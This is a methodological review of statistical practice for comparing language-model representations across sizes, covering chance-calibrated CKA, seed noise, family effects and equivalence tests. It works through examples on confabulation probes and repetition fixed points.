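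The BLOOMZ results help explain this. The average best-layer CKA rose from 0.336 in the smallest model to 0.384 in the largest, while the calibration threshold rose from 0.135 to 0.184, so the gap between them hardly changed. But the best matches and the highest chance scores mostly came from different parts of the network. In 112 of the 136 model pairs, the best match was at a relative depth (a layer's position as a fraction of the total) of 0.9 or more. The highest chance scores came from the first two layers of the language model at every size but one. So calibration lowered the larger models' scores because of high effective dimension in layers that usually had no part in the best match. When Shi and colleagues searched only the second half of each language model, the chance-corrected trend was 0.89 again.

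The same restriction did not restore the trend in LLaMA-1, where the highest chance scores and the best matches are both in late layers. Unbiased CKA is informative here because its chance level is zero in every layer. Before any calibration, its trend in LLaMA-1 was −0.38 at the best layer but 1.00 at both fixed depths, so at least some of the disagreement comes from choosing the best layer. However, no single LLaMA-1 or OpenLLaMA trend is strong evidence, because with only three sizes per family the exact p-value can't go below 1/6.

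Shi and colleagues also tested the role of width directly, in a preregistered analysis. They reduced the activations of every BLOOMZ model to 128 principal components, to give them all the same number of dimensions, and recomputed CKA minus its chance average. The last-layer trend fell only from 0.92 to 0.85, and the mid-depth trend stayed at 0.70. This is good evidence that the number of dimensions doesn't produce the trend in BLOOMZ. Differences in effective dimension could still produce it, because models can spread their variance differently over the 128 components. Under the registered decision rule, the outcome counted as "genuine global loss", but Shi and colleagues point out that this label is false as worded, because the trends at fixed depth survived.

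The two accounts of width can be reconciled. When variance is equal in every dimension, as Gröger and colleagues assume in their derivation, effective dimension grows with width, so either can be used in place of the other. In trained models, width and effective dimension can diverge, and the chance level depends on effective dimension rather than width. Their permutation method doesn't rely on this equal-variance assumption, because it measures the chance level from the activations.

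The choice of preprocessing can reverse a similarity trend. Before computing similarity, Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values and scaled each activation vector to the same length. With both steps, BLOOMZ's mid-depth trends after subtracting chance were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. When Shi and colleagues scaled without clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. The scores without clipping were very small (0.007 to 0.014 for CKA), so the reversal concerns small differences, but it affects the neighbour measure (mKNN) as much as the global one (CKA).

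Gröger and colleagues show convincingly that raw CKA and raw best-layer scores are not comparable across sizes. Their evidence against a global size trend is weaker, because calibrating a maximum over layers can remove the trend. Shi and colleagues don't claim to have shown global convergence, and say the question remains open.

### Near neighbours and distant pairs

The dispute is about how similarity changes with size. Local and global results look quite different on a separate question, which is how similar models are at a given moment. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026), also a preprint, modifies RSA by giving each pair of texts a weight. If near neighbours get a weight of 1 and all other pairs get 0, the score reflects only local agreement, and if all weights are equal, it is ordinary RSA. This puts local and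 global agreement on one scale, which comparing mKNN with CKA can't do.

They applied it to the second-to-last layer of 16 language models, from older encoder models to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Agreement between models was near 0.10 when each neighbourhood contained 0.5% of the texts, about 0.31 at 20%, and about 0.53 over all pairs. Agreement seems much higher on the broad layout, such as which texts are about quite different things, than on the finer distances between similar texts.

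Local agreement can be higher than global agreement, so the definition doesn't guarantee this result. Wu and Khosla simulated 20 points in five classes. When two representations had the same arrangement within classes but placed the classes differently, local agreement was 1.00 and global agreement was 0.14. Shuffling the points within each class while leaving the classes in place gave a local agreement of −0.16 and a global agreement of 0.93. With the same amount of noise, though, a correlation is usually lower over a narrow range of distances than over a wide one, so noise may explain some of the drop from 0.53 to 0.10.

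Wu and Khosla say that low local agreement doesn't contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis. Local agreement can be low on average and still increase with size, while global agreement is high and flat. The two studies also measure different things, since mKNN counts shared neighbours and the weighted RSA compares the order of distances among them. Gröger and colleagues themselves found that models agreed on which points were neighbours but not on the distances between them.

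The number of inputs also affects what counts as local. Shi and colleagues compared the same vision and language models on image sets that grew from 256 to 16,384, and found that the median mKNN fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 with k fixed at 10. The ten nearest neighbours are closer in a larger set, so the test is finer. Scores were much more stable when k grew in proportion to the set, with values for k = 100 within 4% of those for k = 10 at the same ratio. Researchers can therefore compare mKNN values from different studies only if the ratio of k to the number of inputs is similar, and even then the inputs and preprocessing may differ.

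### Matching layers and tokens

To compare individual layers across models of different depths, researchers need to decide which layers correspond. They usually match layers by relative depth. For example, layer 14 of a 28-layer model corresponds to layer 32 of a 64-layer model because both have a relative depth of 0.5.

This assumes that every stage of processing lengthens in proportion to the number of layers, which may not be true. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models from 1B to 32B. For each layer, they trained a linear map to predict the model's final output from that layer's activations, and tracked how the directions that matter most to this map change from one layer to the next. These directions become more stable over the early layers, stay fairly stable through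 the middle and shift again near the end. In Qwen2.5, each extra layer added about 0.11 layers to the first phase, 0.89 to the middle phase and none to the last. In OLMo2, the figures were 0.26, 0.62 and 0.11.

Suppose the last phase takes six layers in both a 28-layer and a 64-layer model. It starts after a relative depth of 0.79 in the first and 0.91 in the second. A comparison at 0.85 would compare the small model's last phase with the large model's middle phase, and any difference would look like an effect of size. This is a reason to repeat the comparison with layers counted from the end, particularly for structures in late layers, although the two ways of counting agree at the very last layer. The evidence for these phases is correlational and comes from only two families, so it isn't a reason to give up relative depth.

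Tokens also need to be matched. Within a family that shares a tokenizer, each row of X and Y can be one token. Across families the tokens don't line up, and the simplest solution is to average activations over all the tokens in a text, as Gröger and colleagues and Wu and Khosla did for their language models. Averaging discards word order and position, so it suits questions about what a text means better than questions about a particular attention pattern. For questions about attention patterns, a researcher can choose words that every tokenizer in the comparison keeps as a single token.

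### A working procedure

For a similarity measure, the following steps deal with most of these problems.

1. Use the same texts for every model, with the same n, the same k and the same way of turning tokens into rows. Choose one preprocessing method in advance, and run a second as a check, since the choice reversed the BLOOMZ trends. If some of the texts are related, such as paraphrases of one sentence, the shuffles need to keep each group together, because the null otherwise treats them as independent.

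2. Fix the rule for choosing layers before computing any scores. Relative depths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 plus the last layer would be reasonable, with a repeat that counts from the end.

3. Compute a permutation null for each model at each of these layers, and report the raw score and the average chance score along with the calibrated one. For example, with invented numbers, a small model might score 0.30 with a chance average of 0.10, and a large one 0.36 with a chance average of 0.15. The apparent size effect of 0.06 is then only 0.01 after subtracting chance.

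4. Report the best layer too, calibrated against shuffled maxima, and say which layer it was and which layer had the highest chance score. If these are far apart, the calibrated trend may have the problem seen in BLOOMZ.

5. If the trends at fixed depth and at the best layer differ in sign, report both, and limit the claim to the layers where the trend appears.

Measures that describe a single model need their own null baselines. A researcher can retrain a probe on shuffled labels to see how well a probe of that width does when there is nothing to find. The probe also needs a baseline for how well the prompts' surface features alone predict the labels. A count of attention heads that meet some criterion needs a threshold that accounts for the total number of heads.

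Even a measure that needs no correction for chance can change for reasons unrelated to model size. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used unbiased CKA to compare Pythia models token by token. Early layers were similar across sizes, and the middle layers of the 1B and 1.4B models also resembled those of the 6.9B model. But the middle layers of the 2.8B model didn't resemble those of any other model they compared from 1B upward. Brown and colleagues suggest the reason may be the size of its attention heads, which have only 80 dimensions each, compared with 128 in the 1.4B and 6.9B models and 256 in the 1B model.

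The two pairs of Pythia models that seemed suitable for testing width alone are 2.8B with 6.9B and 410M with 1.4B. The models in each pair have the same number of heads, so the wider model also has wider heads. A difference within either pair could come from the width of the layer or the width of each head, and no correction to the measure can separate the two.

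## Estimating noise and counting independent models

Two models with the same size and recipe will still give different values of S. A gap between a small model and a large one is informative only if it is bigger than such differences, so researchers need to estimate the noise before they interpret the gap. The noise comes mainly from the random seed of the training run, the choice of test items, the wording of the prompts and the numerical precision of the calculation.

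### Noise from the test

Items, wording and precision are cheap to check, because the researcher only has to run a finished model again.

Test items often come in groups, and related items give less information than the same number of independent ones. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), a preprint on small models acting as agents, measures how much more likely a model becomes to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. One of its two pools has 275 items from only 58 tasks, and items from the same task share a goal and instructions. Gumaan therefore used a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole tasks at random with replacement, keeps all items from each task drawn, and recomputes the average. The middle 95% of the averages from 10,000 repetitions is the 95% confidence interval. To compare two models, a researcher can apply the same method to the difference between their results on each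 item, which largely cancels out variation in item difficulty.

Prompt wording can affect some models more than others. Gumaan measured how changes to an error message affected the log-probability of repeating the failed call, in nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). Shortening the message changed it by −0.28 nats, with an interval that included zero. Quoting the failed call a second time inside the message raised it by 1.31 nats in SmolLM2-135M but by only 0.10 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A gap between two models on one prompt may therefore be specific to that prompt, so averaging over several wordings chosen in advance is safer.

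Numerical precision becomes a problem when it changes along with model size. CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating concepts inside models, used 32-bit numbers for Pythia models up to 410M but a 16-bit format for the 1B model. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, also a preprint, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recomputed CausalGym's scores in 32 bits at three sizes. For a score that involves no training, the recomputed values matched the published ones to two decimals in 19 of 20 cases at 160M and 410M, but in only 6 of 10 at 1B. Precision could explain this pattern, but so could other software differences. No value was off by more than 0.01, so the differences hardly matter here. A measure that sorts models into classes is more vulnerable, because a rounding difference can push a model across a threshold.

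### How much the training seed matters

Seed spread takes the most compute to estimate, because it requires training the model again. The spread can also be very large, as one study of attention sinks shows. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that draws attention regardless of its content. In the preprint *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained transformers of about one million parameters to find a value hidden among filler symbols. They measured the share of attention on the first token, averaged over layers, heads and later positions. Three runs of one architecture that differed only in seed gave 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. A control trained without the auxiliary objective of predicting every next token gave 0.051, 0.046 and 0.050. That objective seems to create the sink in these models.

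The standard deviation across seeds is 0.198 with the auxiliary objective and 0.003 without it, so seed spread can depend heavily on the recipe. Using the control's seed spread for the models trained with the auxiliary objective would underestimate theirs by a factor of more than sixty.

The same preprint shows how a single run can mislead. While choosing their settings, Rizwan and colleagues trained one model on more predictable filler and measured a sink of 0.095, compared with 0.438 on the filler they went on to use. Both values lie within the range that three seeds later gave for one setting, so even this large difference could come from the seed rather than the data. They sensibly used the comparison to pick a setting and did not treat it as a result.

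These models trained on only about 2.3 million tokens, so their seed spread may be a poor guide to that of fully trained models. The *PolyPythias* suite (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence for those. It extends Pythia to ten runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), all on the standard Pile with the same code and hyperparameters. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the way documents are shuffled and packed into training sequences. The suite can't separate these two sources of variation, but a researcher estimating the noise term needs their combined effect.

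Training was mostly stable. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, improved along similar paths in every seed, and their final scores varied little. Answers to individual multiple-choice questions were much less stable, with agreement between seeds settling at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two seeds can therefore encode about the same amount of information and still disagree on many questions, so a small spread between seeds on one measure does not guarantee a small spread on another.

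Two of the ten 410M runs were also outliers. Their training loss spiked, and their final accuracy fell more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before accuracy dropped. Two in ten is a rough estimate of the outlier rate (the 95% interval is about 3% to 56%), but it is high enough to worry about when a conclusion depends on one released model of each size. PolyPythias has no models above 410M, and its largest size was the least consistent, so it gives no reason to assume that variation between seeds disappears in larger models.

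There is some evidence on larger models, but it concerns their outputs rather than their internal structure. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in the preprint *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much models of the same size disagree in their next-token probabilities. Some of their comparisons used different seeds, and others used similar models such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In the public families, disagreement scaled as parameter count raised to a power between −0.118 and −0.200, so a tenfold increase in size reduced it by only 24 to 37%. In their own small character-level models, changing both the initial weights and the data order produced only about 4% more disagreement than changing the initial weights alone. According to the preprint's fitted curve, models that shared their initial weights and the first 0.5% of training, then saw the remaining data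 in different orders, disagreed only about 8% less than independent runs. Changing either the initial weights or the data order alone therefore seems to be enough to produce nearly all of the disagreement.

Three runs with different seeds give a poor estimate of the spread. If the values follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed standard deviation with three runs, and 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten. Three runs are still far better than one, which gives no estimate of the spread.

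For a released model with only one run, a researcher can use the spread across seeds from the nearest-sized model in a controlled suite, while stating that it comes from a different recipe. The variances from the different sources of noise then add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seeds contribute a standard deviation of 0.05, wording 0.02 and items 0.01. The total standard deviation is √(0.05² + 0.02² + 0.01²), or 0.055, for one model and √2 times that, or 0.077, for the difference between two models. A gap would have to exceed about twice this last figure, or 0.15, to stand out from the noise. Testing four times as many items would lower this threshold only from 0.152 to 0.150, because seeds produce most of the noise.

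### Why ten models can amount to two observations

Models from one family share data, tokenizer and much else, so they tend to have similar values of S for reasons unrelated to size. Suppose all five models from family A have a structure that all five from family B lack. The ten models come from only two recipes, and every ingredient that differs between the recipes separates the models equally well. They therefore can't show which ingredient matters, and adding a sixth size to each family wouldn't help. The p-value would be 0.008 if the ten models were independent, because only 2 of the 252 ways of splitting them into two groups of five separate them this cleanly.

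A standard formula for grouped data puts a number on this. With n models in families of m members each,

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the share of the variance in S that lies between families, after allowing for size. Ten models in two families count as 10 if ρ is 0, 3.3 if it is 0.5, and 2.2 if it is 0.9. Once ρ exceeds about 0.17, the effective number is below 6 and so closer to two than to ten.

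Even counting families can overstate the number of independent models. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B contain weights from Llama 3.1 8B, and a model that a developer pruned from the same parent and released under another brand would belong in their group. The character-level experiments of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give an idea of how much shared training matters. By their fitted curve, models that share the first half of training, instead of only the first 0.5%, lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent seeds would show.

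The effective number applies to claims about recipes and to claims that a result holds for language models in general. It doesn't apply to comparisons of sizes within a family, because the shared recipe effect cancels. Five sizes then provide five useful points, but only about the effect of size in that family.

### A separate line for each family

A regression can keep the two kinds of comparison apart by giving every family its own intercept and slope:

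S = a_f + b_f × log₁₀(N / 1 billion) + error,

where N is the parameter count and f is the family. The intercept a_f is the expected value for a 1B model of that family, and b_f is the change in S for a tenfold increase in size. Differences between intercepts estimate the recipe effect at 1B, and differences between slopes estimate the interaction. A pooled fit, which draws a single line through all the models, forces both to zero. If one developer released mostly small models and another mostly large ones, it will report part of the recipe effect as an effect of size.

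Three sizes per family are barely enough to fit this regression, because fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom to estimate the error. Pooling the error estimate across families helps if the noise is similar in all of them. The table shows how many standard errors a 95% interval for one family's slope must extend on either side of the estimate.

| Families with three sizes each | Models | Points left to estimate error | Standard errors on either side |
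|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 2.6 |

With only three model sizes, a researcher can't distinguish a bend in the trend from noise, because a curve with one bend can pass through any three points exactly. Several training runs at each size would allow a test for a bend, because their spread gives a separate estimate of the noise. To generalise to other model families, the researcher should treat each family's slope as one observation and measure how much the slopes vary. With three families, the 95% confidence interval for the average slope extends 4.3 standard errors either way, however precise each slope is.

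### The agents that repeat failed calls

Gumaan's study shows how differently the pooled and within-family fits can be used. It measures behaviour, but the same statistical methods would apply to a structural measure. The study measures corrective gain, which is the log-probability of a call before it fails minus its log-probability after the failure appears in the transcript. A negative value means that the failure makes the model more likely to repeat the call. All six models had negative values on a set of simulated office tasks.

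| Model | Parameters | Corrective gain in nats (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14B | −23.92 (−25.86 to −22.09) |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36B | −18.62 (−21.00 to −16.38) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49B | −13.91 (−16.12 to −11.82) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60B | −21.50 (−25.07 to −18.18) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24B | −12.41 (−15.71 to −9.62) |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71B | −13.91 (−15.53 to −12.35) |

A single line fitted to all six models rises by 9.51 nats per tenfold increase in size, explains 64% of the variance and reaches zero at 37.6B parameters. Gumaan reports this crossing to argue against concluding that models above about 38B learn from their failures. Leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing to between 20B and 79B, and the largest model in the study is less than a tenth the size of even the lower figure. Refitting the line to the values in the table shows that dropping the largest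 SmolLM2 model gives the 20B figure and dropping the smallest gives the 79B figure. An ordinary 95% interval for the pooled slope runs from about −0.5 to 19.5, so even if the six models were independent, the slope would not quite be distinguishable from zero.

The two Qwen models show why the pooled line fits poorly. They are almost the same size but come from different generations with different recipes, and they are 7.6 nats apart, which on the pooled slope would correspond to a sixfold difference in parameters. Their intervals don't overlap, so the choice of test items is unlikely to explain the gap. However, each model is a single training run, and the intervals don't cover variation between training seeds.

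Gumaan rightly bases the claim about size on comparisons within families, but SmolLM2 is the only family with more than one size. A line through its three models has a slope of about 8.9 nats per tenfold increase in size, close to the pooled value, and reaches zero somewhere near 57B. The interval for this slope, roughly −9 to 27, is too wide to be useful because three points leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise. The gain may also level off with size, since the slope is about 12 between 135M and 360M but only 7 between 360M and 1.7B. If that flattening is real, the gain could reach zero far above 57B or never. The data support the modest conclusion that larger SmolLM2 models had less negative gains on these tasks, but they don't locate a threshold.

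### A paired test within families

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared model sizes in a way that avoids most of these problems. They studied interventions that copy one direction of a model's activations from one input to another, and measured the resulting change in the output as a multiple of the change from swapping the whole input. Among other things, they tested whether the largest effect that any single direction can produce grows with model size. They used three sizes each of Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama, with about 84 tasks per family.

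For each task, they took the logarithm of the ratio of the larger model's value to the smaller model's. They took the median over tasks and bootstrapped the tasks to get an interval. Each ratio compares two models from the same family on the same task, so the task's difficulty and the family's intercept cancel. They counted a result as growth only if the interval lay above zero both from the smallest to the middle size and from the smallest to the largest.

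The largest effect passed in all three families. From the smallest to the largest size, it rose by a median of 24% in Pythia, 30% in Qwen2.5 and 41% in Llama. This is stronger evidence than a line fitted to the pooled data would be, because the effect changed in the same direction under three different recipes and the claim covers only the range of sizes measured. With only three families, though, all three would agree in direction a quarter of the time by chance if increases and decreases were equally likely.

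The test still can't isolate size completely. In Qwen2.5 and Llama, the two smaller models use one embedding table for input and output while the largest uses two, and the smaller Llama models are pruned and distilled. Pythia has neither problem and shows the same growth, which makes it the most useful of the three. Growth also varied by type of task. On factual questions, it was 25% in Pythia but only 5% in Qwen2.5 and 4% in Llama. The bootstrap resamples tasks and not training runs, so the intervals reflect only how the results might vary with other tasks on these same models. Retraining Pythia 410M with another seed could shift all 84 ratios at once.

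### When a difference is not significant

A test that finds no significant difference may simply have too little data. Rizwan and colleagues also trained models with a gate on the attention output, which lets a head contribute nothing when no token is useful to it. The average sink fell from 0.316 to 0.261. With three seeds per architecture and the spread described above, a 95% interval for this change runs from about −0.48 to +0.37, which is compatible with the gate removing the sink entirely or doubling it. They rightly call the comparison inconclusive, since earlier work on a 15B model found that such a gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. By the usual formula, detecting a true change of 0.055 four times out of five would take about 180 runs of each architecture.

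To show that two models are alike, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, m, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in either direction, rather than zero as in an ordinary test. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference of −m or lower and one against a difference of +m or higher. If both reject at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the models are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

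As an invented example, suppose two recipes at 1B differ by 0.01 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, and the researcher has set a margin of 0.05.

| Runs per recipe | Observed difference | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.077 to 0.097 | Not significant | Not equivalent within 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −0.029 to 0.049 | Not significant | Equivalent within 0.05 |

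Although the ordinary test gives the same result in both rows, the ten runs support the conclusion that the recipes barely differ, while the three runs are inconclusive.

The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the data, since a wide enough margin will make almost any result look equivalent. A sensible margin depends on the claim. If the disputed size effect is 0.40, a margin of 0.10 would treat a recipe difference smaller than a quarter of that effect as negligible. Rizwan and colleagues similarly set thresholds in advance for a future test of a large released model. They will count the sink as fixed if its share of attention is below 0.05 at every text length and as not fixed if it is above 0.20 at any length, and will report anything in between as inconclusive.

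A statistically significant change can also be negligible. From Llama 3.2 1B to 3B, the largest effect in Tanyel and Ayvaz's test grew by 2.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 4.3%. The effect of the direction that a standard training method found grew by 1.7%, with an interval of −0.7 to 3.7%. They didn't set an equivalence margin. If they had chosen 5% beforehand, both changes would count as equivalent to no change on these tasks, even though the first is significantly above zero. Neither change would count as equivalent with a 2% margin.

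## Running the size-matched peer comparison: two worked examples

A researcher who finds something odd in a small model can often test whether size explains it by comparing the model with existing ones, first with peers of the same size and then with other sizes from its own family. Two 2026 preprints by independent researchers come close to running this full test. One is about whether a model's activations show that it is about to answer correctly, and the other is about models that get stuck repeating a token.

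### The steps in order

1. State the size hypothesis so that it covers more than the model that prompted it. "Qwen3-1.7B lacks this structure because it is small" can't be tested on other models until the researcher adds a range, such as "models below 4B parameters lack this structure".

2. Name the result that would refute the hypothesis, including how far a peer's value must lie from the odd model's value to count. It helps to write down what happens to the claim if that result arrives, because it is easy to find a reason afterwards why a particular peer shouldn't count.

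3. Choose peers within a size ratio fixed in advance, with recipes as varied as possible. Matching on parameter count may not be enough. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, trained small networks on an artificial language and measured how much of each network's representation was specific to one combination of word and grammatical class. That share grew with the width of the hidden layer. For a measure like this, peers should match in width as well.

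4. Measure every model with the same inputs, software and numerical precision. This isn't always possible. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) covers 12 models from 1B to 8B, but its main extraction tool doesn't support SmolLM2 or Mistral, so those four models went through a different one. Running a supported model through both tools would show whether the choice affects the measure.

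5. Fill in the size ladder of the odd model's family, and the peer's ladder too if there is one. New rungs should face the same test as the old ones, as when Tanyel and Ayvaz extended their Qwen2.5 series from 7B to 32B under the conditions they had set for the smaller sizes. Data and compute may still vary from rung to rung, as Singh and colleagues caution about their own ladders.

The size-matched peer comparison comes first because a single counterexample can refute the hypothesis. Comparing models of different sizes within the family then shows whether size still has an effect there.

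### Do a model's activations show whether its answer will be right?

Small models often answer factual questions wrongly in a confident tone. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked whether a model's activations before it writes anything can predict whether its answer will be correct. In Qwen3-1.7B, the main model in the study, the activations added rather little to what could be predicted from the question itself. The size hypothesis is that models with a few billion parameters carry little such information. A differently trained model of that size with a strong signal would refute it.

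The probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt. For each layer, Kazei standardises them, reduces them to 16 principal components and fits a logistic regression, a classifier that draws one flat boundary between questions the model will get right and questions it won't. He fits the classifier on four fifths of the questions and tests it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every question has been tested. The probe's score is its accuracy at the best layer.

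A high score on its own doesn't show that the model represents how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model does well on questions about capital cities and badly on questions about film directors. Its activations at the end of the prompt record what the question is about, so a probe could predict correctness from the topic alone. A classifier without access to those activations could do the same.

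Kazei therefore fits four classifiers that see only the prompt. One uses the words in the question, and another uses numeric features of the text. The other two add the question's subject area and then its expected difficulty. The best of these is the prompt-feature baseline, and the structural measure is

margin = accuracy of the best probe − accuracy of the best prompt-feature classifier,

in percentage points. Each test uses equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so guessing scores 50%. Kazei repeats it on 30 random subsamples and reports the average, lowest and highest margins.

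Choosing the best of 29 layers gives the probe a slight advantage over the best of four baselines. When Kazei shuffled the labels, the margin still averaged 0.6 points, and 5% of shuffles gave more than 1.3. A margin of about one point is therefore not evidence that the probe beats the baselines. The advantage is too small to matter for the results below, which come from PopQA, a set of short factual questions generated from Wikidata.

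| Model | Parameters | Correct answers in the sample | Average margin | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 354 | +4.35 | 2.11 to 6.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2B | 131 | +24.94 | 20.57 to 29.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0B | 129 | +5.77 | 2.34 to 11.61 |

Llama has nearly twice as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, so the comparison would be poor without Qwen3-4B in the last row. Qwen3-4B is only about 25% larger than Llama, which makes it a reasonable peer, and including it places Llama between two Qwen models in size. Llama's margin is almost 25, but it would be about 5 if parameter count alone determined it.

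Going from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, which is 2.4 times larger, adds 1.4 points, while switching from Qwen3-4B to a slightly smaller Llama adds 19. Even if we take the lowest margin for Qwen3-1.7B and the highest for Qwen3-4B, they differ by 9.5 points, less than half of the 20.6-point gap between Qwen3-1.7B and Llama. This is good evidence that parameter count isn't the main reason for the gap.

### What Llama's larger margin consists of

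The "incorrect" answers in this test include refusals. Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions and Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7%, so Llama's probe might have been predicting refusals rather than mistakes. Kazei reran the test without the refusals. Llama's margin fell to 20.76 and Qwen3-1.7B's to 3.31, so refusals explain only a small part of the difference.

The accuracies behind these two margins are less tidy.

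| Refusals removed | Probe | Best prompt-feature classifier | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 82.4% | 61.6% | 20.8 |
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 79.2% | 75.9% | 3.3 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2% | 56.5% | 17.7 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 69.4% | 60.0% | 9.4 |

On PopQA, the two probes are about 3 points apart and the baselines are 14 points apart, so over four fifths of the difference in margin comes from the baselines. This doesn't support Kazei's argument that Llama's lower baseline doesn't explain the gap. It seems easier to predict from the question alone whether Qwen3-1.7B will get a PopQA question right than whether Llama will.

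Sample size may contribute, because a classifier based on words usually improves with more examples, and the Qwen classifiers had about 710 questions while the Llama ones had about 204. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-4B had about as many correct answers as Llama in the main test and still had a small margin.

A high baseline also leaves the probe less room to improve. On PopQA, Llama's probe closes 54% of the gap between its baseline and perfect accuracy, compared with 14% for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the figures are 41% and 23%. Llama's activations seem to add more, but the margins of 25 and 4 exaggerate how much the two models differ internally, because part of the difference between those margins comes from which questions each model can answer.

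The ordering also reverses on ConfabQA, Kazei's own set of 784 questions, where the margin over all questions is 0.94 for Llama, 4.30 for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.98 for Gemma 2 2B. Llama's margin is probably small because it answered 80.7% of the questions about earlier events correctly but only 0.2% of those about events after the training cutoff, so a question's category nearly determines whether Llama gets it right and the activations can add little. The finding applies only to PopQA and TriviaQA, and Kazei measured Qwen3-4B's margin only on PopQA.

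Testing the probes on questions from a different dataset, without refitting them, provides some support. Llama's probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the average advantage fell below zero. Llama's signal is therefore less tied to one set of questions, as we would expect if it reflected something general about the model's knowledge.

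### What the Llama result leaves open

Llama 3.2 3B is the only Llama model in the study, so we can't tell how the margin changes with size under Llama's recipe. It might rise steeply, even though it hardly changes under Qwen's. Running the same probe on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B would help check this.

Kazei drew three samples of 800 questions for Qwen3-1.7B but only one for Llama. The samples' seeds select questions, and none of the models has a second training run. The 30 subsamples don't fully make up for the single Llama sample, because each uses all 131 of Llama's correct answers and only the incorrect ones change. The reported range therefore understates how much the margin would vary with new questions. With about 260 questions per subsample, an error of several points would not be surprising, but an error of 19 points would.

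Inheritance is harder to rule out because Meta pruned Llama 3.2 3B from an 8B model, where the signal may have already formed. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) includes a similar warning that its three Llama models may be more alike than independently trained models because they share a parent.

Kazei favors post-training as the explanation. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that finds questions the model answers confidently but wrongly and trains it to refuse them. The Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe no such stage. Learning when to refuse might require an internal signal of what the model knows, which would fit both Llama's high refusal rate and its larger margin. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B have similarly low refusal rates and similarly small margins.

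This is plausible, but nobody manipulated the post-training, and the two recipes also differ in pretraining data and much else. A developer may also leave a training stage out of its report. Measuring the margin on Llama's base model would be an easy first test, since a signal already present there couldn't come from post-training. Gemma 2 2B would add a third recipe, and Kazei already has its PopQA answers. Kazei acknowledges that family and post-training remain confounded, and proposes changing the recipe within one family.

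### Which models get stuck on one token?

Language models tend to fall into repetitive loops when they always choose the most probable next token. Some researchers attribute this to repetition in the training text, and others to mechanisms in the trained network, such as circuits that copy earlier text. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 finished models using a measure that requires no prompts or sampled text.

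The measure starts from two random tokens. The researcher finds the model's most probable next token, drops the older of the two tokens and repeats:

next token = most probable token given only the last two.

Nothing after the starting pair is random, so a given pair always leads to the same path. In an invented example, the pair "red chair" leads to a full stop, then two newlines. If the most probable token after two newlines is a third newline, every later token is also a newline, and the newline is a fixed point. If the most probable token is instead "The", the path moves on and may return to the newline many times without staying there.

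The fixed-point fraction, φ, is the share of 96 random starts that end at a token that leads to itself. Vera Zúñiga also records the modal share, the share of starts that end at the most common endpoint, whether or not it is a fixed point. He set the classification rule before seeing the data. A model is a "funnel" if both shares are at least 0.30, "fragmented" if φ is at least 0.30 but the modal share is below 0.20, and "none" if φ is at most 0.10. Anything else is "borderline". Eight of the 17 models are funnels, and they come from seven families.

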